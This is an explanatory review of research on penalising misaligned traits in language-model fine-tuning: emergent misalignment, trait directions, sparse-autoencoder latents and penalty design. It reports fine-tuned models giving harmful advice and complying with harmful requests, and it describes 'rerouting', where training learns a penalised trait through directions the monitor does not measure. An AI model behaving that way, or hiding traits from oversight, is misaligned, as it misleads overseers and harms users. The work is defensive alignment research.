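# Penalising misaligned traits during fine-tuning, and how training routes around the penalty

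## Emergent misalignment and the idea of penalising a trait

A trait penalty is an extra term in the loss used to train a language model. The term grows as the model's internal state shifts towards an unwanted trait, such as a readiness to give harmful advice, which pushes training to fit the data in some other way. Most work on such penalties dates from 2025 and 2026. It responds to a finding from early 2025 that a model trained on bad examples from one narrow subject can start to behave badly on subjects the examples did not cover.

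### Fine-tuning, activations and directions

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on a very large body of text. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, often a few thousand prompts, each with the response the developer wants. At each step the training program computes the task loss, a number that is high when the model gives the wanted responses a low probability. It then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, slightly to lower the loss.

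Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. The model uses W + s·BA in place of a matrix W, where s is a fixed scale and A and B are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank. A 3,584 × 3,584 matrix holds about 12.8 million numbers, while a rank-32 correction to it needs only about 229,000. Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment, used rank 32 on open models, and many later experiments use the same setting. LoRA is also convenient for writing a penalty because switching the correction off restores the original model, which can then serve as a reference.

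A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked with two fairly small models from the Qwen2.5 family. The smaller has 36 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers, and the larger has 28 layers and activations of 3,584.

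An activation of 3,584 numbers is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Many traits correspond roughly to directions in that space, and activations shift along a trait's direction when the model shows the trait. The simplest way to find a trait direction is a difference of means, which subtracts the average activation from responses without the trait from the average activation from responses with it. If v is the resulting vector, scaled to length one, then the dot product h·v measures how far an activation h lies along the trait direction.

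Researchers also use probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise a concept from a model's activations. A probe may detect a concept that the model doesn't act on. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on reasoning problems and found that both then complied with harmful requests more often, even though a probe for whether a request was harmful still reached an accuracy of 0.98.

Testing whether a direction affects behaviour requires an intervention. Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction to the activations, giving h + αv, or subtracts it. If adding v brings out the trait and subtracting v weakens it, the direction has some causal effect on the behaviour.

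Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is called a latent and has its own direction. In practice, a trait often matches one latent or one direction well enough for steering to work, but nothing guarantees that it will.

### The discovery of emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on the narrow task of answering requests for Python code with code that contained security holes, without mentioning them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including suggestions of violence as a way to make money quickly. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

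The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code when the prompts gave a benign educational reason for it. So the security holes alone were not enough to cause the change, and what the examples implied about the assistant writing them seems to have mattered.

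A few months later, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied the mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They reproduced the insecure-code result and got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives the example of a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, which listed robbing a bank first when asked for quick ways to make money.

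Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, and narrowed the latents to ten that could steer misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment, almost completely in the model trained on insecure code but less in the one trained on bad legal advice.

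Wang and colleagues' explanation starts from pretraining, where a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. Strengthening a malicious or sarcastic character makes bad advice more probable, which lowers the loss on a dataset of bad advice, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. They offer this only as a plausible account, but it makes a trait penalty look promising, because if a few internal features produce the broad change, one might suppress those features and let the model learn the rest.

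Later work has reproduced the effect many times, but inconsistently. Schreiber and Goldstein found it in GPT-4o, but consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (weights). Other groups have induced it with bad advice in models as small as half a billion parameters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on thirteen datasets and scored the change on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). Model averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 with no clear link to size, although the largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the study could not test for a threshold at 200 billion. The model that scored 0.001 has an unusual design, and LoRA left part of the machinery in 48 of its 64 layers untouched, which may explain the score. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also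 reproduced emergent misalignment and found it very sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. Anyone testing a penalty therefore needs to show that the same model becomes misaligned when trained on the same data without the penalty, because otherwise it might have stayed aligned anyway.

Misalignment directions also vary between datasets. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that separately fine-tuned models develop similar directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found this similarity among datasets written as advice, but not between advice and code. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated), while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Deleting the insecure-code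 direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. The phrase "the misalignment direction" can therefore mislead by suggesting there is only one, and a penalty built on one dataset may have little effect on another.

### The penalty, and two other ways to use a direction

In its general form the objective is

total loss = task loss + λ × trait penalty

where λ, the penalty strength, is a number the developer chooses. At λ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning. As λ rises, a change to the weights that strengthens the trait has to lower the task loss by more to be worth making.

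The penalty can take several forms. Zhu and colleagues penalise the square of the distance that activations have moved along a direction since training began. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) compares chosen latents with those in a frozen copy of the original model and penalises only movement towards misalignment. A strong penalty of this kind cut emergent misalignment by 93% on average over six subjects. Performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%, and the share of incoherent answers rose by just under three percentage points.

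Older methods use the same formula with a much broader penalty. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tested one of these, KL regularisation, which penalises any change in the model's output probabilities. It suppressed emergent misalignment but also interfered with a harmless arithmetic task that required the model to depart from its usual behaviour. A trait penalty is meant to avoid this interference by penalising only one kind of change.

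Projection removes the component along the same direction, v, from every activation at a layer, replacing h with h − (h·v)v on every forward pass (each time the model processes text). There is no penalty to weigh against the task loss, because the component is gone at that layer. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* describes a method of this kind, which deletes the latents for unwanted concepts during fine-tuning. A penalty does not edit the activations, so the model can still use the direction if doing so lowers the task loss enough. The penalty affects the finished model only through the weights learned in training.

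Steering shifts every activation by the same amount along the trait direction v, wherever the activation already lies along it. Developers can subtract the direction when the model is in use, which changes its answers but leaves its weights as misaligned as before. They can also add the direction during training and remove it afterwards. Kaczér and colleagues reason that if the trait is already present in the activations, the data puts less pressure on the weights to produce it.

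### Why not filter the data

Developers could instead remove the bad examples before training. This is sensible where they can recognise them, and they don't need to catch every one. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and saw misalignment only once bad examples made up 25% of a health dataset or 75% of a code dataset. However, the activation of their toxic persona latent had already risen at 5%, when the behavioural misalignment score was still zero. This is some reason to monitor a model's internals even when its training data is mostly clean.

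Sometimes, though, the training data contains nothing harmful to filter out. The reasoning problems that Zhu and colleagues used had no harmful content, yet after training on them, the share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10% to 20% for the smaller model and from 13% to 25% for the larger one. They describe the effect as conditional because it did not appear in a 14-billion-parameter model of the same family or in two models from other families. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some.

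Filtering can also fail when the responsible training examples seem easy to find. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove habits such as heavy bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid from the open model OLMo. Removing the examples that seemed responsible often had very little effect. Harmful traits might respond differently from these quirks of style, but Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found the same problem with blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For some small sets of prompts, the behaviour remained when the prompts were dropped but disappeared when a different model wrote the responses. The trait apparently came from the model that wrote the training data, through something a content filter did not catch.

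Sometimes the developer does not own the training data, or wants to keep it. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service trains on whatever its customers upload. A customer may want a narrow behaviour that looks bad out of context, such as writing vulnerable code for security exercises, without making the model malicious in general.

There are alternatives to a penalty. Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by mixing well-chosen good examples into the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training earlier, which avoided misalignment in five of the seven runs where it had appeared, while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned of the task. A trait penalty is worth its added complexity only if it improves on these simpler methods.

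### The trait and its description

The problem with the objective is that its two terms measure different things. The penalty measures one description of the trait, either a direction at certain layers or a handful of latents. The task loss depends on the model's output, and it falls whenever the model makes the training responses more probable, by whatever internal means. According to Kaczér and colleagues, emergent misalignment occurs when pushing the model towards a bad persona is the best way to minimise the loss on the fine-tuning data. The penalty does not change the data, so that incentive remains.

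The incentive looks strong. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose as the loss on the narrow data fell. They also varied the learning-rate schedule to look for a solution that fitted the data equally well with less misalignment, but did not find one. Kaczér and colleagues cite a possible explanation from Soligo and colleagues (2026), whose work suggests that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment on one subject only, and is more stable.

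How directly the task loss and the penalty conflict depends on the data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu train on bad advice and want the model to keep giving it within the subject it covers, so the two conflict from the start. In the reasoning experiments of Zhu and colleagues, no example calls for unsafe behaviour. The conflict there is a side effect, because the direction for correct reasoning points slightly away from the direction for refusal, so a penalty would probably work more easily.

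Even so, a penalty on one direction constrains only one dimension out of 3,584 at each layer it covers in the larger of their two models. A change to the model that does not affect h·v adds no penalty, even if it produces the same behaviour by another route. Rerouting, which some papers call circumvention or obfuscation, is learning the penalised trait through directions, layers or codes that the penalty does not measure. Both of these groups report signs of it. A developer who sees a penalty close to zero at the end of training therefore cannot tell from that value whether the model never picked up the trait or learned it in a form the penalty does not measure.

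## Finding the directions or features to penalise

A developer has to choose what to penalise before training starts. The usual starting point is a difference of means, the average activation when a model shows a trait minus the average when it shows the opposite. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) computed this difference for seven traits, including harmlessness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation) that called for the trait and five that called for its opposite. They paired each prompt with 30 questions and recorded the activation at the last token before the answer, which gave 150 activations for the trait and 150 for its opposite. To choose a layer,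 they steered the models with candidate directions from several layers and looked for one that changed the answers substantially but kept them coherent.

A developer could also train a probe on the same 300 activations and penalise the direction it learns. This may seem better, because the probe is trained to separate the two sets as well as possible.

### Why a good detector can be a poor target

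Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire compared the two kinds of direction in an image classifier in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). The classifier had to tell landbirds from waterbirds, but every landbird in the training photographs appeared against land and every waterbird against water, so it could score perfectly by using only the background. To discourage this, the researchers included in the training loss a penalty that grew with the classifier's dependence on a "background" direction. They froze the part of the model that produces activations and trained only the part that uses them to classify images, so the activations were the same whichever direction they penalised.

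Each classifier's score was its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst, and guessing would give 50%. Penalising the difference of means gave about 90%, while penalising the direction of a logistic probe fitted to the same balanced set of images gave about 80%.

The two directions differ because the difference of means shows how activations move when the background changes, while a probe finds the direction that best predicts the background. The probe's direction may tilt away from the difference of means to cancel out unrelated variation. If v is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations (a table of how their coordinates vary together), a least-squares probe learns a direction proportional to Σ⁻¹v. In general, the two directions agree only if the activations vary equally in every direction.

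A penalty on a probe's reading can miss a change that a penalty on the difference of means would catch. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The trait raises the first by 1 and doesn't change the second, while random noise moves both together with a correlation of 0.9. The difference of means is (1, 0). The probe direction is proportional to (1, −0.9), because subtracting most of the second coordinate cancels the shared noise. If fine-tuning then shifts the activation by (0.9, 1), the trait coordinate rises by 0.9, so a penalty on the difference of means would rise. But the dot product of the shift with the probe direction is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so a penalty on the probe's reading would stay at zero.

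Fel and colleagues also tested directions between and beyond these two. They chose each direction to maximise R² × Vᵞ, where R² measures how well the direction predicts the background, V is how much the activations vary along it, and γ sets the weight on V. The best pure detector (γ = 0) did worst, with an accuracy of 61% to 63%. Accuracy was roughly level from γ = 1 (the difference of means) to γ = 2, then fell as the direction turned towards whatever varied most in the images. The difference of means therefore doesn't need to be exactly right to work well.

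The same distinction applies to sparse autoencoders. Each latent has an encoder direction, which detects the feature in an activation, and a decoder direction, which writes it back in. Fel and colleagues recommend using the encoder to detect features and the decoder to choose what to constrain.

This comparison comes from images and frozen activations, so the gap could be larger or smaller in a language model whose activations change during training. Fel and colleagues did use a difference of means successfully against sycophancy in OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The training tokens that activated this direction most strongly were mostly formatting and sentence boundaries, much like those for a random direction. Researchers often check a direction by reading its top-activating text, which in this case would have led them to reject a direction that worked.

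### Selecting latents by their effect on behaviour

Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the latents for BLOCK-EM by testing what each one did to the model's answers. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 latents at layer 20 of 32. To get the misaligned model that the method needs for comparison, they first fine-tuned a copy on bad financial advice without any penalty. They then used the same 44 prompts, not tied to any one subject, for all three stages of selection.

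The first stage measures how much each latent's average activation changes from the original model to the misaligned one. It keeps the 250 latents whose averages rise most and the 250 whose averages fall most.

A latent can shift during fine-tuning without affecting behaviour, so the second stage tests each candidate by steering. Steering the original model in the direction the latent shifted should induce misalignment, and steering the misaligned model in the opposite direction should reduce its misalignment. Each candidate's score is the rise in misalignment in the first test plus the fall in the second. This left about 80 latents, 40 that had risen and 40 that had fallen. Even with one answer per prompt, testing 500 candidates on two models with 44 prompts requires 44,000 answers. Testing every latent would require more than 11 million, so the cruder first stage is necessary.

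The second stage uses the same steering strengths for every latent, which can be too weak for some and strong enough to ruin the text for others. The third stage therefore tests a range of strengths for each latent and finds the strongest at which a judge model marks no more than 10% of answers as incoherent, off-topic or absurd. It then compares the latents at those strengths and keeps the best 20. Without the 10% limit, a latent that turned every answer into nonsense would seem to repair the model very well, because nonsense doesn't count as misaligned.

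The result is a list of 20 latents, each with a sign showing whether it rose or fell in the misaligned model. The steering tests use decoder directions, but the penalty acts on the latents' activations, which the encoder computes. By Fel and colleagues' argument, the encoder is the detecting side, so the model may have some room to learn to write the same feature without raising those activations.

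Several controls suggest that the selection matters. Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce emergent misalignment, but this is a fairly weak test because most latents are inactive on any given text, so penalising them probably constrains very little. In a harder comparison, penalising the 20 latents with the largest shifts, without the two steering stages, helped much less than the full selection did. Many of the largest changes during fine-tuning therefore seem to have been side effects. Randomly reassigning the signs also made the penalty less effective. So did constraining only the latents that had risen or only those that had fallen, which suggests that becoming misaligned involves losing some features as well as gaining others.

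Misalignment also fell as Ustaomeroglu and Qu increased the number of penalised latents from 1 to 20, with a pronounced drop at about 13. To test whether the three latents added between 10 and 13 were especially important, they penalised only those three, which had a weak effect. It seems more likely that the latents can partly substitute for one another, and that a penalty works well only once it covers enough of them. The threshold of about 13 comes from one model and one autoencoder, and could differ for another pair.

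Ustaomeroglu and Qu built 15 more sets of latents by comparing the original model with different misaligned models or changing the ranking rule, but no version was consistently better at a given size. Moving the procedure to the final layer made it much less effective, although the autoencoder for that layer came from a slightly different version of the model. At high penalty strengths, the penalty also worked better on the 44 prompts used to select the latents than on 29 new ones. Developers who select latents this way should therefore test the penalty on prompts not used for selection.

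### Extracting a subspace from the untouched model

BLOCK-EM requires training a misaligned model first. A difference of means can also capture more than the trait. If the harmful answers in a comparison are also shorter or blunter than the harmless ones, the direction will partly represent length or bluntness. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* warns that this could affect its own direction, which comes from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers.

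*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) avoids both problems by using only the original model and keeping the text identical. The model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, first generates a response under a neutral system prompt. It then processes that response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the response tokens are identical, any difference in the activations over them must come from the description of the speaker.

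Nadaf averaged the difference over each response and repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions, then used singular value decomposition to find the four directions that best captured these differences. The directions span a "persona subspace" of the model's 5,120-dimensional activations. Nadaf built one for each of four subjects, including code and sport.

The four subspaces overlapped heavily. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0, the average overlap was 0.513, while two random four-dimensional subspaces would score about 4/5,120, or 0.0008. Tone could have caused this overlap, so Nadaf repeated the procedure with descriptions of writing style. The style subspaces overlapped even more, at 0.801, probably because formal and casual writing differ in similar ways across subjects. A high overlap between subjects therefore isn't enough to identify a persona.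 Nadaf then combined the subspaces for each kind of contrast into a shared core. The persona core overlapped the style core by only 0.182 and a similar core for topic by 0.097, so the persona core contains some style but is mostly something else.

Adding the subspace to the original model's activations caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers, while a random vector of equal size had no such effect. Projecting the subspace out throughout fine-tuning prevented misalignment, but also hurt performance on the narrow task. The subspace overlaps with the direction for the model's ordinary assistant character (average cosine similarity 0.565), so projection might have worked only by disrupting that character. When Nadaf removed the shared part from the subspace, projecting out the rest still prevented misalignment.

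These results all come from one model. There is also some evidence that a persona produced by a prompt differs from one produced by training. Li and colleagues trained four models on insecure code and found that misalignment was strongest on prompts whose activations were close to those of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.75 between distance and misalignment. When they instead told the original models to be evil, the correlation varied by model from −0.66 to +0.69. A subspace taken from prompts may therefore contain directions that fine-tuning doesn't use, or miss some that it does. In Nadaf's model, projection with such a subspace worked during training, but projecting it out of a model that was already misaligned removed only 36% of the misalignment. Either the remaining misalignment depended on other directions, or projection is less effective after training.

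### How much of the trait one direction covers

Soligo and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for a single direction, arguing that models made misaligned by different datasets converge on similar directions. They computed a difference-of-means direction from a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on bad medical advice. Projecting this direction out of another version, trained to recommend extreme sports, reduced its misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to prepare a penalty before seeing the fine-tuning data.

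Later work has found the same pattern by other means. Nadaf measured how three fine-tunes, on medical advice, financial advice and extreme sports, had shifted the model's activations. The shifts had a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for comparable random changes to the weights. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* looked at attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens, in a smaller model trained on the same three subjects. The same three heads were among the top five contributors to the misalignment direction in every version. Replacing the outputs of all five with those of the original model cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial version, while doing the same to random heads did not reduce them. The drop was smaller in the medical version, from 38.9% to 22.9%, and the test used only nine prompts. BLOCK-EM's latents chosen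 on financial advice also worked on other subjects, and those chosen on health advice worked on finance.

However, most of these datasets consist of bad advice in reply to a question. Li and colleagues showed that this format matters by rewriting the medical dataset as code while keeping its content. The misalignment direction from the rewritten dataset had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the original direction, which had a similarity of 0.80 with the direction from a dataset about unpopular tastes in art and music. Deleting the insecure-code direction from a medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 15.28%, while deleting the model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%. Penalising a direction is different from deleting it and might not backfire in this way, but the result is a good reason to extract the direction from data in the same format as the fine-tuning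 set.

A second difficulty is that, even within one dataset, the difference of means can miss a direction that causes misalignment. Soligo and colleagues trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which can only add multiples of a single vector to the activations. The vector it learned made the model misaligned, yet its cosine similarity with the difference of means at the same layer was 0.04. Random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.014 in magnitude, so the learned vector and the difference of means were almost unrelated. A penalty on squared movement along the difference of means would count only 0.04², or 0.16%, of the squared movement along the adapter's vector.

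The two directions have more in common than this suggests. Removing the difference of means from the adapter's vector reduced misalignment by 30%, so the small part they share contributed to the misalignment. Steering with each vector separately produced changes in later layers that had a similarity of 0.42 to each other. Different routes to misalignment may therefore partly converge in later layers, and a penalty that also covers those layers might catch a route that a single-layer penalty misses.

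A shared direction can also be too broad. Nghiem and colleagues tracked their seven trait scores during fine-tuning on four datasets and found that one combination of the scores accounted for 78.6% of the variation between runs. But in two of the four models, harmless training on school mathematics moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, only less far. A penalty on that direction would resist both. Distance did not reliably indicate misalignment either. Two runs of one model moved equally far but gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time, and all seven scores were needed to tell them apart.

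"Misalignment" may be too coarse a target for the penalty. Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A direction averaged over all misaligned answers will mostly represent the common kinds, so penalising it may do little to prevent a rare kind that the developer cares about more.

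The obvious response is to penalise several directions at once. Fel and colleagues did this with a classifier for collapsed lungs that had learned to look for the chest drains used in treatment. Penalising a subspace of eight directions worked better than penalising one, perhaps because drains vary in position and angle. But each added direction also limits what the model can learn. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, penalising larger sets of latents generally reduced misalignment further, but sets that were large enough also tended to weaken performance on the narrow task. Larger sets worked best with a weaker penalty, and a strong one could destabilise training.

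## Writing the penalty into the loss and setting its strength

Once a developer has a direction or a set of latents, they must decide which changes should raise the loss, and by how much. Fel and colleagues start from a strict version of the problem, in which training minimises the task loss while keeping the trait penalty below a fixed tolerance. A looser version adds λ times the penalty to the task loss, which discourages the trait without ruling it out.

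Suppose the loss includes a penalty λd², where d is the distance moved along a trait direction, and moving along that direction lowers the task loss at a rate g. The total loss then changes by λd² − gd, which is lowest at d = g/(2λ). Doubling λ halves the remaining movement, but no finite λ brings it to zero.

### Squared displacement along a direction

Zhu and colleagues penalise a squared distance of this kind in their Safety-Direction Penalty, which they published in August 2026. For each layer ℓ in a chosen set M, they compute the displacement

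d_ℓ = (h_ℓ − h_ℓ⁰) · v_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation in the model being trained, h_ℓ⁰ is the original model's activation on the same text, and v_ℓ is a direction of length one. The trait penalty is the average of d_ℓ² over the layers in M. Averaging instead of summing keeps the penalty from growing with the number of layers.

The direction here is a difference of means that points from compliance to refusal, so a negative displacement means the model has moved away from refusing. Zhu and colleagues computed it from 520 harmful requests, pairing each once with a compliant answer and once with a refusal. They used the same refusal text every time, which removes differences in style but may also tie the direction to that wording.

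The square penalises a move towards refusal as much as an equal move away from it. This gives some protection against the model learning to refuse everything, but it also penalises any change that would make the model safer. Zhu and colleagues used the square because, when they fine-tuned the smaller of their two models without a penalty, some layers moved towards refusal and others away from it. The shifts almost cancelled, with an average of −0.013, so a penalty on the average displacement would have missed them.

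### A one-sided penalty on latents

In BLOCK-EM, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalise movement in one direction only. Let K⁺ be the selected latents that rose in the misaligned model and K⁻ those that fell. If z_k is the activation of latent k in the model being trained, and z_k⁰ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model, the penalty for one token is

Σ over K⁺ of max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)² + Σ over K⁻ of max(0, z_k⁰ − z_k)²

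Training averages this over the tokens of the response and leaves out the prompt. A small example with three latents shows how it works:

| Latent | Original model | Model in training | Penalised change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should not rise | 0.2 | 0.5 | Rise of 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Should not rise | 0.4 | 0.1 | None | 0 |
| Should not fall | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fall of 0.2 | 0.04 |

The total is 0.13 before multiplying by λ. A two-sided penalty would add another 0.09 for the second latent, even though the decrease in that latent moves the model further from misalignment.

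The comparison with the original model matters as much as the one-sidedness. A latent for villainous characters should activate when a user asks for a villain's dialogue, as it does in the original model. Penalising the activation itself would discourage this legitimate use, whereas BLOCK-EM penalises the latent only when it is more active than in the original model on the same text. The comparison requires an extra forward pass through the original model at every training step, but with LoRA it doesn't require a second copy of the model.

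### Penalising the use of a concept

Both penalties restrict how strongly a trait appears in the activations, which is sometimes the wrong thing to restrict. A model has to recognise that a request is harmful in order to refuse it, so a penalty that weakened its representation of harm could make it less safe. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish expressing a concept from relying on it. In their example, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender, but the score it gives should not depend on gender.

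Their reliance penalty needs a single output number, s, such as the score a classifier gives to one class. The version they call gradient × input computes

ν = (∇s(h) · v) × (h · v)

and penalises the average of ν² over the training examples. The first factor is the slope, meaning how much s changes for each unit of movement along the trait direction v. The second is how far the activation lies along v. Their product estimates how much the concept contributes to the output. If an activation lies 2 units along v and the slope is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.36. If the later layers learn to ignore v, the slope falls to zero and so does the penalty, although the activation still lies 2 units along v and a probe could still read the concept.

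However, the product is also zero when h · v is zero. If the earlier layers are trainable, the model can satisfy the penalty by no longer representing the concept. This happened when Fel and colleagues trained every layer of their bird classifier and recomputed the background direction during training. The average activations for land and water backgrounds merged when the penalty used gradient × input at the last layer, but stayed apart when it used the slope alone. A developer who wants to keep the concept readable can treat h · v as a constant when computing the weight updates (a "stop-gradient"), so that the penalty no longer directly pushes it toward zero.

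### How much strength buys

Penalty strengths can't be compared directly between methods, because each penalty has its own units. Zhu and colleagues used λ = 0.5, while Ustaomeroglu and Qu used values up to 100,000. The large values make sense for latents whose activations change by small amounts. At λ = 1,000, the token in the table above would add 130 to a loss that is typically around 1 or 2 per token. At that strength, a single latent would need to rise by only 0.03 to add about 1. At λ = 100,000, a rise of 0.003 would add the same amount.

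Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured the effect of λ with their 20 selected latents, again training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice. Each run made one pass, or epoch, over 5,900 examples, about 92 weight updates. They tested the models on the 29 prompts they had not used to select the latents. Two judge models scored the answers from 1 to 5 for misalignment, and a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. The results are averages over both judges and three training runs with different random seeds.

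The original model gave no misaligned answers, and ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate to 40%. A penalty with λ = 1,000 cut it to 21%. The model gave almost no incoherent answers at this setting, and about as much bad financial advice as before. At λ = 100,000 the misalignment rate fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent.

Incoherent answers don't count as misaligned, but this can explain only part of the improvement. Even if every incoherent answer were counted as misaligned, the rate would be 14.8%, still far below 40%. Refusals stayed rare at every penalty strength, so the models did not improve by refusing to answer.

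An intermediate strength, λ = 13,000, gave the better compromise described earlier, an average reduction of 93% across six subjects, with two runs per subject and a small loss of coherence and narrow-task performance. It was one of several strengths scored on the same 29 prompts, and a developer who picks the best-looking strength this way will probably get a slightly worse result on new prompts. The same procedure gave curves of a similar shape on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

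They also report a set of 42 latents that did better still, but they give its gain in narrow-task performance at λ = 10,000 as 40% in one place and 25% in another, so the 20-latent results are a safer guide.

The value of the penalty during training is little help in choosing λ. In these experiments it stayed close to zero at all the strengths tried, including those that left a good deal of misalignment, so the developer has to train models at several strengths and test their behaviour. Strengths spaced by factors of three or ten are a sensible start because the useful range is hard to guess, and λ = 0 should be among them. Each model needs scores for general misalignment, coherence, refusals and the narrow task, since a strong penalty can improve the misalignment score by making any of the others worse. The best strength also depends on the length of training. All the BLOCK-EM results above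 come from a single epoch, and misalignment returned when training continued.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with four other methods, each at a range of strengths: KL regularisation, adding a trait direction during training, subtracting one afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompts so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. For a given level of narrow-task performance, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than any of the other four. The comparison did not include mixing good examples into the training data, which worked best in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, so it is unclear whether a trait penalty improves on that method, the simplest strong alternative.

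### Choosing the layers

BLOCK-EM acts on a single layer, partly because a sparse autoencoder works only on the layer it was trained for. A penalty on a difference of means can cover any number of layers, and Zhu and colleagues developed a procedure for choosing them.

They first fine-tuned each model on the reasoning data without a penalty. At every layer, they then compared the activations before and after training using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same set of inputs. CKA equals 1 when the arrangements match, so 1 − CKA measures change. They computed this change for 300 harmful requests and for 300 harmless ones, then divided the first by the second. A ratio above 1 means that training changed the model's representation of harmful requests more than its representation of harmless ones.

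In the larger model, the ratio was highest in layers 15 to 19, where it ranged from 1.25 to 1.50. In the smaller model, it was high in layers 20 to 26 and peaked at 2.27 in layer 23. Some of the smaller model's early layers also had high ratios, but their activations had hardly changed, so the ratio there was mostly noise. This method therefore requires checking the size of the change as well as the ratio.

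Penalising layers 15 to 19 was enough for the larger model. In the smaller one, the penalty reduced displacement in layers 20 to 26 almost to zero, yet the model remained as unsafe as before. Zhu and colleagues then found that the layers after 26 were still displaced as much as without a penalty. They extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32, the whole continuous stretch with a ratio above 1, and safety recovered. In the larger model, however, extending the penalty past the stretch where its ratio was above 1 made the model less safe.

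With these layers and λ = 0.5, the penalty reversed the loss of safety:

| Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned, no penalty | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled, smaller model | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, larger model | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Science questions correct, smaller model | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| Science questions correct, larger model | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |

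The safety results are fairly convincing for a test of 300 requests. The smaller model fulfilled 30 of them, down from 61, and judging the same answers repeatedly changed the rate by little more than one percentage point. But Zhu and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed.

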